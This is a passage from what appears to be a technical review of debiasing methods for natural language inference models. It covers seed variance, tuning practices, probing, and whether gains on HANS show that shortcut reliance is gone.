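The product of experts achieves its gain with a drop of about one point in BERT's accuracy on MNLI (84.6% to 83.7%) and no drop on SNLI (80.1% to 80.2%). Accuracy rose from 62% to 71% on neutral MNLI pairs with a negated hypothesis, which are natural examples that break the cue, though there are only 87 such pairs. On the three rounds of ANLI, the debiased BERT scores 22.9%, 28.4% and 29.9%, and the debiased RoBERTa scores 31.8%, 27.4% and 29.8%, all below the 33% expected from guessing.

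Retraining only BERT's last layer on balanced groups reduced the average Δp by 62%, compared with 52% for the product of experts. It also lowered MNLI accuracy by 3.4 points and did not meaningfully improve accuracy on HANS. A model can therefore become less sensitive to the edits without getting better at the items that the cue makes hard.

It is also unclear how much of the HANS gain depends on modelling overlap. Individual words can't express overlap, but when Ravuru and Srivastava built the bias model from the ten words most associated with a label, the product of experts still reached 60.5% on HANS in a single run. Similarly, He and colleagues' hypothesis-only bias model raised BERT's HANS average to about 67%, close to the 69% from overlap features. But they trained the debiased BERT for twice as many passes as the ordinary one, which may explain part of the gain. Karimi Mahabadi and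 colleagues saw no gain from hypothesis-only debiasing.

### Small costs in two recent SNLI studies

Adding training pairs can avoid the waste of down-weighting, and Wu and colleagues' generated datasets do this on a large scale. Jaimes added pairs with edited premises in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*. A small ELECTRA encoder's SNLI accuracy fell from 89.4% to 88.4%, while its consistency on original and edited pairs rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. The 468 test edits come from the same procedure as the training edits and target the same kinds of phrase, so some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with how GPT-5-mini edits a caption, as with training on HANS's own templates.

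Mathew, using the same encoder and a method that is effectively a form of reweighting, reports a drop of only 0.2 points in SNLI accuracy (89.3% to 89.1%). Agreement between the main model and a hypothesis-only bias model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. Interpreting this change requires the bias model's accuracy, which the paper gives as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in another. The higher figure can't be right for these items, because models with accuracies of 89.1% and 57.7% must both be correct on at least 46.8% of them, which is more than the 45.0% on which the two models agree.

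With the lower figure, two models with unrelated errors would agree about 44% of the time, so there is little evidence that the debiased model follows this bias model. But a hypothesis-only accuracy of 45.8% is very low for SNLI, where Jaimes got 61.6% with the same encoder. The bias model evidently missed many of the cues, so its weights could not have lowered in-distribution accuracy or improved robustness by much.

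### What stronger pretraining changes

Better encoders can raise in-distribution accuracy and robustness together. In the weighted sum, they reduce *u*, the share of pairs on which the cue is the best evidence the model has. This also means that debiasing lowers in-distribution accuracy less. With the same overlap features, DRiFt reduced MNLI accuracy by 13.4 points for Decomposable Attention, 9.2 for ESIM and 2.8 for BERT.

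Changing the encoder often helps more than debiasing. In *UNMASK*, RoBERTa with ordinary training averages 74.5% on HANS, almost ten points above the best debiased BERT. On SNLI's hard subset, Liu, Zheng and colleagues measured 82.7% for RoBERTa with ordinary training, about what Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues got from BERT with the focal loss. RoBERTa's overall accuracy is also two points higher. Debiasing adds less to RoBERTa than to BERT, with the product of experts gaining 3.5 points on HANS compared with 11.4.

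Model size complicates such comparisons. *Generative vs. Discriminative*, a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, calls it a known confound and matches capacity in its controlled experiments. Model size can't explain much of the difference in *UNMASK*, which uses the base versions of both encoders. These are similar in size, but RoBERTa was pretrained for longer and on far more text.

Tu and colleagues removed training pairs that contradict the cues from MNLI and found that pretrained models still need some of them. Pretraining also doesn't help equally with every structure. Ordinary RoBERTa gets 81% of the non-entailed lexical overlap items right, but only 41% of the constituent items and 30% of the subsequence items. On a different task, detecting toxic comments, it scores three points lower than BERT on the worst group of comments that mention a demographic identity, so a stronger encoder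 can also rely more on a cue.

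## Random seeds, tuning and fair comparison between methods

Two training runs on the same pairs produce different models if their random seeds differ, because the seed determines details such as the order of the pairs. The two models will score almost the same on MNLI, but their HANS scores can differ by more than most debiasing methods gain. A comparison based on one run of each method may therefore rank the methods in the wrong order.

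### Why equally accurate runs behave differently

Only 261 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs contradict the lexical overlap heuristic. If such pairs are equally rare in the matched development set, six or seven of its 9,815 pairs contradict it. A run that gets them all right and a run that gets them all wrong then differ by 0.07 points in accuracy, so the development score can't separate the two runs.

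*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls this situation underspecification. It makes scores vary more between runs, whereas a test set that is simply harder lowers every run's score by a similar amount.

McCoy, Min and Linzen measured the spread in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training pairs. Development accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. On HANS, the entailed items also gave stable results, but the non-entailed ones did not:

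| Non-entailed HANS items | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| Overlap: subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Overlap: "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Overlap: passives | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |
| Subsequence, all | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
| Constituent, all | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |

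Scores on the passives vary little because every run fails on them, so a small spread isn't a sign of reliable reasoning. McCoy, Min and Linzen suspect that the loss has many minima that BERT is equally likely to reach, and that a run ends up in one of them by chance. Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found that the runs that do well on the overlap items and the runs that do badly lie in separate low-loss regions.

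All 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT, and their results might vary more if the pretraining were repeated too. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 versions of BERT pretrained from different seeds, so that researchers can check whether a finding holds for the training procedure or only for one copy of the model.

### Why template-made test sets vary most

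Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, covered more models and test sets with fewer runs, training eight models on SNLI and MNLI together with ten seeds each. BERT's standard deviation was 0.2 points on MNLI, 0.4 on SNLI's hard subset, 1.5 on HANS and 3.8 on the number stress test. RoBERTa-large varied even more on the number test, with a mean of 61.3% and a standard deviation of 5.3 points.

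To find the source, they split the variance of accuracy *A* over *N* items into two parts. Let *Cᵢ* be 1 if a run gets item *i* right and 0 if not. Then

Var(*A*) = (1/*N*²) Σ Var(*Cᵢ*) + (2/*N*²) Σ_{i<j} Cov(*Cᵢ*, *Cⱼ*).

The first part of the variance comes from items whose results change independently between runs, and it shrinks as the test set grows. The second part comes from items whose results change together. For BERT on HANS, the first part alone would give a standard deviation of 0.10 points, compared with the actual 1.51. The actual variance is about 230 times larger, so accuracy on HANS's 30,000 items varies about as much as it would on 130 independent items. The model tends to get items from one template right or wrong together, so generating more of them hardly reduces the variance.

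Results can vary little across seeds on the HANS average and still vary widely on individual groups. The standard deviation is 1.5 points on HANS but 12 points on the overlap items, which are one group of six and so add only about two points to the spread of the average. Similarly, in Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' experiments, the product of experts has a standard deviation of 0.6 points on the HANS average and between 3 and 8 points on the three non-entailed groups.

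### How many seeds a comparison needs

In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues trained each method five times. Their HANS averages, with standard deviations, were 64.9% ± 2.4 for the learned-mixin, 69.2% ± 2.6 for the product of experts and 69.1% ± 1.2 for confidence regularisation. The standard error of the difference between two methods with *n* runs each is

SE = √((*s₁*² + *s₂*²)/*n*),

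where *s₁* and *s₂* are the standard deviations. For the product of experts and the learned-mixin, this gives √((2.6² + 2.4²)/5) ≈ 1.6 points. The difference is 4.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 8.0. The product of experts is probably better, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. Its 0.1-point lead over confidence regularisation has an interval of roughly three points either way.

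The next table turns the question round. It gives the true difference that a standard *t*-test at the 5% level would detect four times out of five, for a standard deviation of 2.5 points (typical of the first two methods) and of 12 points (BERT on the non-entailed overlap items):

| Seeds per method | HANS average (SD 2.5) | Non-entailed overlap items (SD 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.7 points | 37 points |
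| 5 | 5.1 points | 24 points |
| 10 | 3.3 points | 16 points |
| 25 | 2.0 points | 10 points |
| 100 | 1.0 points | 5 points |

Three seeds are enough to confirm a gain of about eight points over ordinary training, but even five can't reliably rank two debiasing methods that are two or three points apart, as many published ones are. Five seeds also give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary between seeds. Confidence regularisation's standard deviation of 1.2 points is compatible with a true value between 0.7 and 3.4, so these runs don't establish that it is more stable than the product of experts.

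Sanh and colleagues used six runs, which was enough for one of their comparisons but not for another. Adding the ordinary loss to their product of experts lowered accuracy on the non-entailed overlap items from 74.6% to 66.0%, but the standard deviations were 10.5 and 20.2 points, so the drop could easily be due to chance. The same change lowered accuracy on the non-entailed subsequence items from 35.7% to 18.0%, a drop of over four times its standard error.

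### Choosing settings without a development set

Researchers must choose the debiasing strength, the number of training epochs and the checkpoint to test. Many challenge sets have no development split for making these choices, so researchers tune on the test set, tune on in-distribution data, or keep settings from earlier work. The approach they take can change how the methods rank.

Clark and colleagues tuned the entropy penalty of their learned-mixin on the test set, which they call an important caveat. Chance alone can make such tuning look successful. If ten settings were equally good and runs had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the best of ten runs, one per setting, would on average score almost four points above the true level. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (Rajič, Stresec and colleagues, 2022) marks its highest debiased focal loss result, 72.0% on HANS, as tuned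 on the test set. That result is almost three points above the 69.2% of Clark and colleagues' reweighting, but with its other published setting, debiased focal loss scores 69.3%, level with reweighting.

**Tuning in-distribution.** Rajič and colleagues tested plain focal loss, which has no bias model and down-weights items on which the main model itself is already confident. They first used early stopping, keeping the checkpoint with the lowest loss on MNLI's mismatched development set. BERT's HANS averages over five runs were:

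| Checkpoint | Ordinary training | Focal loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 52.2% | 59.5% (γ = 5) | 7.3 points |
| No early stopping | 64.8% | 65.2% (γ = 0.5) | 0.5 points |

Training for longer helped more than changing the loss, and it left focal loss with almost no advantage. This fits Tu and colleagues' observation that HANS scores keep rising after MNLI accuracy levels off. Tuning on in-distribution accuracy would also have ruled out γ = 5, the better setting for HANS, because BERT's MNLI accuracy fell from 83.8% with ordinary training to 82.7% at that setting. Since debiasing often lowers in-distribution accuracy, such tuning tends to select the weakest version of a method.

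Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in BERT without any debiasing. They split each challenge set, chose the checkpoint on 80% of the items and tested it on the rest. Choosing the checkpoint this way instead of on MNLI raised the score from 61.6% to 64.3% on HANS and from 41.1% to 48.2% on the number test. Both parts of such a split share templates, so this is close to tuning on the test set.

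Picking the seed that scores best on in-distribution data may not help. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 runs of BERT on a paraphrase task, in which the top 15% of seeds on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on an ordinary test set.

Because they lacked a development set, Utama and colleagues left the learned-mixin's penalty at its default of 0.03. Clark and colleagues had selected that value on HANS, so it was already tuned to the test set. It also suited other cues badly. With a hypothesis-only bias model and the same penalty, MNLI development accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.5%. The learned-mixin's poor result there may be due more to the penalty than to the method.

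A separate out-of-distribution development set avoids some of these problems. In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020), Clark and colleagues tuned on 4,400 hard items from MNLI's matched half and tested on another 4,400 from the mismatched half. The items differ, but tuning still reveals what kind of cue the test targets. With HANS, one could similarly tune on some templates and test on others.

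### How much the designer knew about the test

Debiasing methods also differ in how much their designers know about the cue the test set targets. Designers may know the cue itself (word overlap, for HANS), only its type (some pattern in the hypothesis), or nothing about it.

A method that uses the known cue may score higher because of that extra information rather than a better way of training. Clark and colleagues give an example from reading comprehension, where a test set adds distracting sentences to each passage. Their bias model looked for sentences that share words with the question. The distracting sentences never repeat the question's pronouns or numbers. When the researchers removed those words from the bias model's input and changed nothing else about the method, the main model's F1 score rose from 48.3 to 51.8.

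In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama and colleagues compared the two extremes on HANS, where their BERT baseline scored 61.5%:

| Method | Cue known | Nothing known | Nothing known, bias model flattened during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 69.2% | 68.6% | 69.7% |
| Product of experts | 67.9% | 68.5% | 66.8% |
| Confidence regularisation | 69.1% | 67.7% | 67.1% |

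They conclude that the automatic bias model works equally well. The differences are at most two points, too small for five runs to resolve, and the first column comes from earlier papers with their own training settings. Results on MNLI also differ, with the product of experts scoring 2.2 points lower with nothing known than with the cue known.

The choice of test set also affects which method looks better. The version of confidence regularisation that targets overlap was designed for HANS, and it scores higher there than the version that uses no prior knowledge of the bias. On four other NLI datasets, however, the overlap version gained an average of 0.4 points over ordinary training and lost accuracy on two, while the version without prior knowledge gained an average of 1.1 points and improved on all four.

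Tuning can introduce prior knowledge of the cue into a method that doesn't otherwise need it. Rajič and colleagues class focal loss as needing no such knowledge, which is true of the loss itself, but they chose γ on HANS for their comparison with other methods.

### When the test becomes the target

In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), Teney, Kafle and colleagues examined what happens when a whole field works this way, and related it to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. They studied VQA-CP, a benchmark for answering questions about images. Its makers rearranged an existing dataset so that the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test. The test distribution is often roughly the inverse of the training one, so if "yes" is the common answer to a type of question in training, "no" is common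 in the test.

Teney and colleagues identify three faults in how researchers used the visual question answering benchmark VQA-CP. Most methods relied on knowledge of how the split was made. Almost all used the test set to select models because there was no official validation set. And most researchers measured in-distribution accuracy only after retraining on the original dataset, whose answers are more balanced.

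To demonstrate the first fault, they built methods that are useless by design. One ignores the image and draws answers at random, favouring those that were rare in training. Another takes an ordinary model and always discards its top answer. The table gives accuracy on yes/no questions:

| Method | VQA-CP test | Held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 43.0% | 79.5% |
| Random answers, inverted | 83.3% | 55.4% |
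| Ordinary model, top answer discarded | 82.4% | 44.1% |

The best earlier method in their comparison, a learned-mixin, scored 72.8% on the test questions. A third method trains the model to avoid the correct answer when the image is a random one. At its strongest setting, overall test accuracy rose from 38.8% to 55.4%, higher than any earlier method they list, but accuracy on held-out training questions fell by 10.5 points. Retraining on the original dataset hid most of this loss, making it appear to be only 2.7 points.

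Selection on the test set is fully a problem for NLI, while reliance on the test's construction is only partly one. On HANS, inverting the cue can raise the score on the non-entailed half but not the average. Hard subsets are closer to VQA-CP, since a model gains there just by avoiding the hypothesis-only classifier's answer. A method can also rely on the test's construction more subtly. Clark and colleagues' bias model for HANS takes as input whether every hypothesis word occurs in the premise and whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, which are two of the properties that define HANS items.

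Researchers retrain models for the in-distribution check mainly in visual question answering. NLI researchers normally test one trained model on both MNLI and HANS, but a related problem occurs in *Mind the Trade-off*. Utama and colleagues train one model not to rely on word overlap and another not to rely on hypothesis cues, and test each only on the challenge set for its own cue. Their results therefore don't show that a single model can handle both.

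### What to report

A fair comparison runs every method, including ordinary training, in the same code, with the same number of training passes and the same effort spent on tuning. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reimplements the methods in one codebase for this reason. Copying scores from other papers easily introduces errors. For example, Rajič and colleagues' comparison table lists a gain of 6.4 points for a product-of-experts method that scores 67.9% on HANS. That gain is relative to the 61.5% baseline in Utama and colleagues' paper. It would be 3.1 points relative to Rajič and colleagues' own baseline of 64.8%.

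Every score, including those of competing methods, should be reported with the number of seeds and a standard deviation, for each HANS group as well as the average. Wu and colleagues averaged five runs on HANS for their generated datasets but not for the product of experts, so the 5.3-point gain they report from combining the two is hard to judge. Zhou and colleagues recommend also reporting the two parts of the variance, and Sellam and colleagues offer a bootstrap (resampling) method that accounts for variation between pretrained models and for the limited number of test items.

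Authors should also state which data they used to choose each setting and what they knew about the cue beforehand. If they tuned on the test set, they should report the result at the untuned setting alongside the tuned one. Teney and colleagues add a useful check: if the debiasing term causes the gain, the size of the gain should vary with the term's strength.

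## Whether a higher score shows that the shortcut is gone

Suppose a debiasing method raises BERT's HANS score by ten points, over enough seeds to rule out chance and with settings chosen on other data. It is tempting to conclude that BERT no longer relies on the shortcut. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. BERT failed before debiasing because it followed the cue.
2. Debiasing made BERT rely on the cue less, and didn't just make it rely on the cue in the opposite direction.
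3. The cue no longer drives BERT's predictions.
4. The gain carries over to other tests.

### Did the model fail because of the cue?

A model could misclassify non-entailed HANS items because their sentence forms are rare in MNLI, or because it never learned a construction such as the passive. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, explain why a challenge set can't fully separate these causes from a shortcut. To change the correct label while keeping the word overlap complete, the set's makers have to change something else, such as the word order or the voice of the verb, so the score also depends on how well the model handles that change.

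Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with pairs from MNLI's development set in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise:

| Model | HANS: entailed | HANS: non-entailed | MNLI, high overlap: entailed | MNLI, high overlap: non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

They suggest that HANS is harder partly because it uses constructions that are rare in MNLI. But the two sets also differ in word overlap. Every HANS hypothesis uses only words from its premise, whereas many of the MNLI hypotheses contain a new word that may give the answer away.

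That difference seems to matter a great deal. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, trained models on MNLI and tested them on SNLI, sorting the pairs by the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise:

| Overlap | BERT: entailed | BERT: non-entailed | RoBERTa: entailed | RoBERTa: non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
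| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2% | 86.2% | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5% | 95.1% | 78.5% | 93.8% |
| Above 0 to under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

With complete overlap, BERT does as badly on the non-entailed pairs as it does on HANS, even though these pairs are ordinary captions. One example pairs "The young lady is giving the old man a hug" with "The young man is giving the old man a hug". The failure therefore doesn't require unusual syntax.

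Label errors may exaggerate how poorly BERT does on non-entailed pairs with complete overlap. SNLI has fewer than 800 such pairs, compared with about 17,000 entailed ones, based on percentages from Gururangan and colleagues. If annotators had mislabelled only 2% of the true entailments as non-entailed, those pairs would make up nearly half of the smaller group. But even if BERT had answered all of them correctly and been marked wrong, it would still get only about a quarter of the remaining pairs right.

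BERT has often learned the grammar it needs, since training on swapped subjects and objects also improved its accuracy on other constructions. In Min and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose from 33% to 83% on relative clauses, such as the premise "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" with the hypothesis "The banker called the tourists". It rose from 2% to 50% on pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" with "The managers heard the secretary". But accuracy on passives was only 1%, even after training on 1,215 passive examples. The shortcut explains errors on many HANS templates well, but the errors on passives probably involve grammar that BERT hasn't learned.

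The source of the shortcut is less clear. Rajaee and colleagues tested BERT on HANS before any NLI training by having it fill a blank between each item's two sentences with "yes", "maybe" or "no". It got 57.5% of the entailed items right and 53.1% of the non-entailed ones. After 32 training examples, the scores were 98.3% and 3.3%. They conclude that the bias comes from fine-tuning, not pretraining.

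Only about 0.6% of MNLI pairs have complete overlap between premise and hypothesis, so a small training sample probably contains hardly any. BERT must have extrapolated from partial overlap, or pretraining had already disposed it to predict entailment when the two sentences are similar. Balancing the labels at each level of overlap helped only a little. After training on 512 balanced examples, BERT still scored 86.8% on entailed items and 15.8% on non-entailed ones, and results varied widely between runs.

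### Less reliance, or reliance in the opposite direction

A model that answered "non-entailment" whenever every hypothesis word occurred in the premise, and otherwise behaved like ordinary BERT, would score 100% on HANS's non-entailed items while still depending on overlap as much as ordinary BERT does. It would lose only about half a point on MNLI, because so few pairs there have complete overlap.

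Its HANS average of 50% gives it away, but a partial reversal is harder to spot. A model that can work out 40% of the items under each label and answers "non-entailment" on the rest scores 40% on entailed items and 100% on the others. Its average of 70% would be the same if it followed the heuristic or tossed a coin when unsure, so only the gap between the labels shows which way it guesses. Let *k* be the share it can work out and *q* the probability that it answers "entailment" when unsure. Its accuracy on entailed items is *E* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*q*, and on non-entailed items it is *N* = *k* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *q*). Solving for the two unknowns gives

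*k* = *E* + *N* − 1,  *q* = (1 − *N*) / (1 − *k*).

Rajaee and colleagues report both HANS scores for BERT with three remedies. One is training for 20 passes instead of three. Another is further training on 66,000 "forgettable" MNLI pairs, which a simple bag-of-words model never learned or learned once and then forgot. The last is a product of experts with a very small BERT as the bias model. The two right-hand columns are calculated with the formulas above:

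| Training | Entailed | Non-entailed | Worked out (*k*) | "Entailment" when unsure (*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.5% | 29.3% | 28% | 98% |
| 20 passes | 99.0% | 32.6% | 32% | 99% |
| Forgettable pairs | 91.8% | 55.9% | 48% | 84% |
| Product of experts | 71.6% | 62.2% | 34% | 57% |

The product of experts has the best score on non-entailed items, but mostly because it changed how BERT guesses. It raised the share of items that BERT can work out without guessing by only six points, which could be chance with three seeds. Training on forgettable pairs raised that share by 20 points. These estimates are rough because one label may be easier for a model to work out than the other.

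The same calculation helps interpret another of their experiments, in which they removed 6,350 non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap before the extra training on forgettable pairs. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 60.8% on non-entailed HANS items and rose from 88.1% to 95.9% on entailed ones. Because the average hardly changed, they infer that such counterexamples are not the main reason the method works. By the formulas, RoBERTa could work out 58% of the items with the counterexamples and 57% without them, but its rate of answering "entailment" when unsure rose from 72% to 91%. Removing the counterexamples apparently affected how it guessed more than how many items it could work out. However, RoBERTa had already seen them in its first round of training, so the experiment doesn't show that it could do without them.

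He and colleagues produced an outright reversal on HANS by deleting every training pair that their bias model got right. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* points out that, in visual question answering, a method may exploit an inverted test set without anyone intending it, because choosing settings on the test set favours those that invert the cue.

Debiasing can also leave part of a shortcut in place. In the SNLI results above, BERT recognises only 55.5% of entailments when fewer than a fifth of the hypothesis words occur in the premise. Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse bias, since low overlap seems to push models towards "non-entailment". For example, "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside", though the two sentences share no words. None of the three remedies noticeably improved accuracy on such cases, and some reduced it. HANS can't reveal the problem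 because all the words in its hypotheses also occur in the premises.

These entailments may simply be harder, since recognising them takes knowledge of word meanings and of the world. Joshi and colleagues trained a large RoBERTa only on high-overlap pairs with balanced labels, so that overlap could not predict the label. It still did poorly on low-overlap entailments. A model can therefore fail on them without having learned the cue from its NLI data. But this RoBERTa saw no low-overlap pairs in training, so its failure is ambiguous in the same way as BERT's failure on HANS.

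### What a model encodes and what it uses

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov trained probes to find out what happens to the cue inside a model. A probe is a small classifier trained on a frozen model's vectors. Here, a linear probe predicts from BERT's vector for a sentence pair whether the pair contains the cue, for instance whether every hypothesis word occurs in the premise. Half of the pairs contain the cue, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

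Accuracy alone doesn't show how easily the probe finds the cue. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measure how many bits it would take to send the correct answers to someone who already has the vectors. The sender transmits the answers in blocks and retrains the probe after each one. An answer to which the current probe gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits. The compression score is

*C* = *L*_uniform / *L*_online,

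where *L*_online is the total cost with the probe and *L*_uniform is the cost without it, which is one bit per yes-or-no answer. For 1,000 pairs, a *C* of 3.2 means a cost of about 313 bits, and a *C* of 4.8 about 208. A higher score means that the cue is easier to extract.

Some of their results for word overlap, with models trained on MNLI, were:

| BERT model | Compression | Probe accuracy | HANS, non-entailed overlap items |
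|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 91.7% | 65.3% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2% |
| Debiased focal loss, small bias model | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

Ordinary training makes the cue easier to extract, and every debiasing method tested on MNLI makes it easier still. The best evidence that debiasing causes this comes from the focal loss experiments, which raised γ from 1 to 4 and changed nothing else. The stronger the debiasing, the easier the cue was to extract. Probe results for other linguistic properties, such as tense, changed only slightly after debiasing.

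Their correlations between extractability and robustness are weaker evidence. Six of the seven are positive, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76, and the other, for negation on MNLI, is −0.26. Each is based on only six to eight models, and none is significant at the usual 5% level. On SNLI, overlap was less extractable from two debiased models than from the ordinary model, yet both did better than it on HANS.

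A natural reply is that a model need not use everything its vectors contain. Mendelson and Belinkov themselves allow that greater extractability isn't necessarily bad. Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that a good NLI model has to encode cues such as overlap and negation. They describe a feature *x* and a label *y* by two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if *x* were different, among items that have both *x* and *y*.
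- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding *x* would produce *y*, among items that have neither.

The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "actor" in the hypothesis with "teacher", or with most other words that aren't synonyms, breaks both the overlap and the entailment. Overlap is therefore often necessary for entailment, but HANS shows that it isn't sufficient. By contrast, a model can safely ignore a director's name in a film review, because the name is neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive verdict. To reject "The doctor paid the actor", a model has to match the words and then check who paid whom, and a probe can detect this matching.

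Joshi and colleagues tested this by adding an irrelevant cue to MNLI, two exclamation marks that usually appeared with the neutral label. They measured compression, which is higher when a probe can extract a feature more easily. When they balanced the training data so that the marks no longer predicted the label, compression for the marks fell from 47.6 to 10.2. Balancing the data for overlap barely changed compression for overlap (3.6 compared with 3.5). They then used linear erasure to remove overlap from RoBERTa's vectors. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap had dropped sharply by the time the probe could barely detect overlap, whereas erasing the exclamation marks did little harm.

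The probing results therefore refute the idea that debiasing removes the cue from the model, but they don't show that the cue still causes wrong answers. Showing that requires changing the cue and observing the prediction. In one such test, on UNMASK's edited pairs, a product of experts roughly halved BERT's sensitivity to the cues without eliminating it.

### Gains that stay on one test set

If a debiased model had learned to judge the relation better, it should also improve on tests of other weaknesses. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, debiased BERT against three cues separately and tested each model on a range of datasets. These are their results for the product of experts, as medians of three runs:

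| Test set | Ordinary | Against overlap | Against hypothesis cues | Against length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8% | 71.0% | 63.8% | 59.5% |
| SNLI's hard subset | 72.2% | 71.4% | 71.8% | 72.3% |
| *HypoNLI*'s hard set for MNLI | 73.9% | 70.1% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| Pairs with misleading words | 65.4% | 64.2% | 68.9% | 66.9% |
| Antonyms and replaced words | 85.6% | 87.8% | 85.0% | 85.5% |
| Premise and hypothesis swapped | 82.6% | 81.7% | 82.3% | 83.7% |
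| Length stress test | 82.2% | 81.7% | 81.1% | 82.7% |
| Average of four general datasets | 58.0 | 56.6 | 56.7 | 57.5 |
| MNLI | 83.5% | 82.8% | 83.3% | 80.9% |

Debiasing against overlap raised the score by seven points on HANS and by two on replaced words, but the other scores fell, mostly by about a point. Many of these drops are small enough to be due to chance, and the largest, on *HypoNLI*'s hard set, is 14 of about 370 items. Still, there is no sign of a general improvement. Debiasing against hypothesis cues did not help even on the two hard sets built from hypothesis cues.

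When Liu and colleagues tried to handle all three cues together, multiplying the three bias models lowered the HANS score to 61.5%, and multiplying their item weights lowered it to 54.6%. The best combination was an ensemble of three separately debiased models, which scored 72.5% on HANS and did no worse on MNLI or the general datasets. But they don't compare it with an ensemble of three ordinary BERTs, so some of that gain may come from combining models.

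Changing the encoder or adding data improved scores more broadly. The large RoBERTa model with ordinary training beat BERT on every test set in the study, and its average on the general datasets was eight points higher. Adding SNLI, ANLI and a collection of converted datasets to MNLI raised the smaller RoBERTa model's HANS score from 72.0% to 77.0%, and its general average from 62.0 to 63.4.

Rajaee and colleagues seem to have found more transfer. Their product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on WANLI, a dataset that GPT-3 generated and people filtered, from 56.9% to 71.6%. But before any NLI training, BERT scored 58.0% on WANLI, slightly more than after ordinary training, despite scoring only 42.0% on MNLI. Because they merge neutral and contradiction into one label, a model might gain on WANLI just by answering "entailment" less often.

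### Switching to another cue

A model that gives up one shortcut may pick up another that the test set doesn't measure. Nobody knows all the cues in natural data, so Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built six tasks with exactly two cues each. Three tasks use number sequences. In one of them, the model judges which of two sequences starts with the larger number. The other three use sentence pairs and test synonyms, logical operators or common sense. The known cue is a particular word or number, and the hidden cue is a match between the two inputs. Both cues predict the label but are independent of each other.

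They debiased BERT against the known cue only, then measured how often its answer agreed with each cue. Agreement of 50% means that BERT doesn't use the cue. For reweighting, the results were:

| Task | Known cue, before and after | Hidden cue, before and after | Accuracy without cues, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger first number | 99% → 50% | 53% → 59% | 94.5% → 94.0% |
| Larger sum | 98% → 50% | 61% → 90% | 83.0% → 80.1% |
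| Divisibility of a sum | 98% → 50% | 69% → 100% | 49.9% → 49.9% |
| Synonym or antonym | 90% → 49% | 75% → 100% | 67.6% → 67.1% |
| Logical operators | 85% → 49% | 64% → 90% | 100% → 99.7% |
| Common sense | 92% → 47% | 73% → 100% | 50.2% → 51.1% |

BERT had switched to the hidden cue, especially where it couldn't do the task, and its accuracy on items without either cue hardly changed. Yet a test of the known cue alone would suggest complete success on every task. The product of experts gave similar results. Ravichander and colleagues write that debiasing consistently increases reliance on the hidden cue, but their own figures for confidence regularisation show a small decrease on three of the six tasks.

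When the hidden cue was removed from the data and only the known cue remained, reweighting raised accuracy on the first-number task from 86.7% to 95.5%, but accuracy on the common-sense task stayed near 50%. Debiasing can thus help only if the model is able to learn the task. Ravichander and colleagues reached the same conclusions with DeBERTa-large, a stronger encoder.

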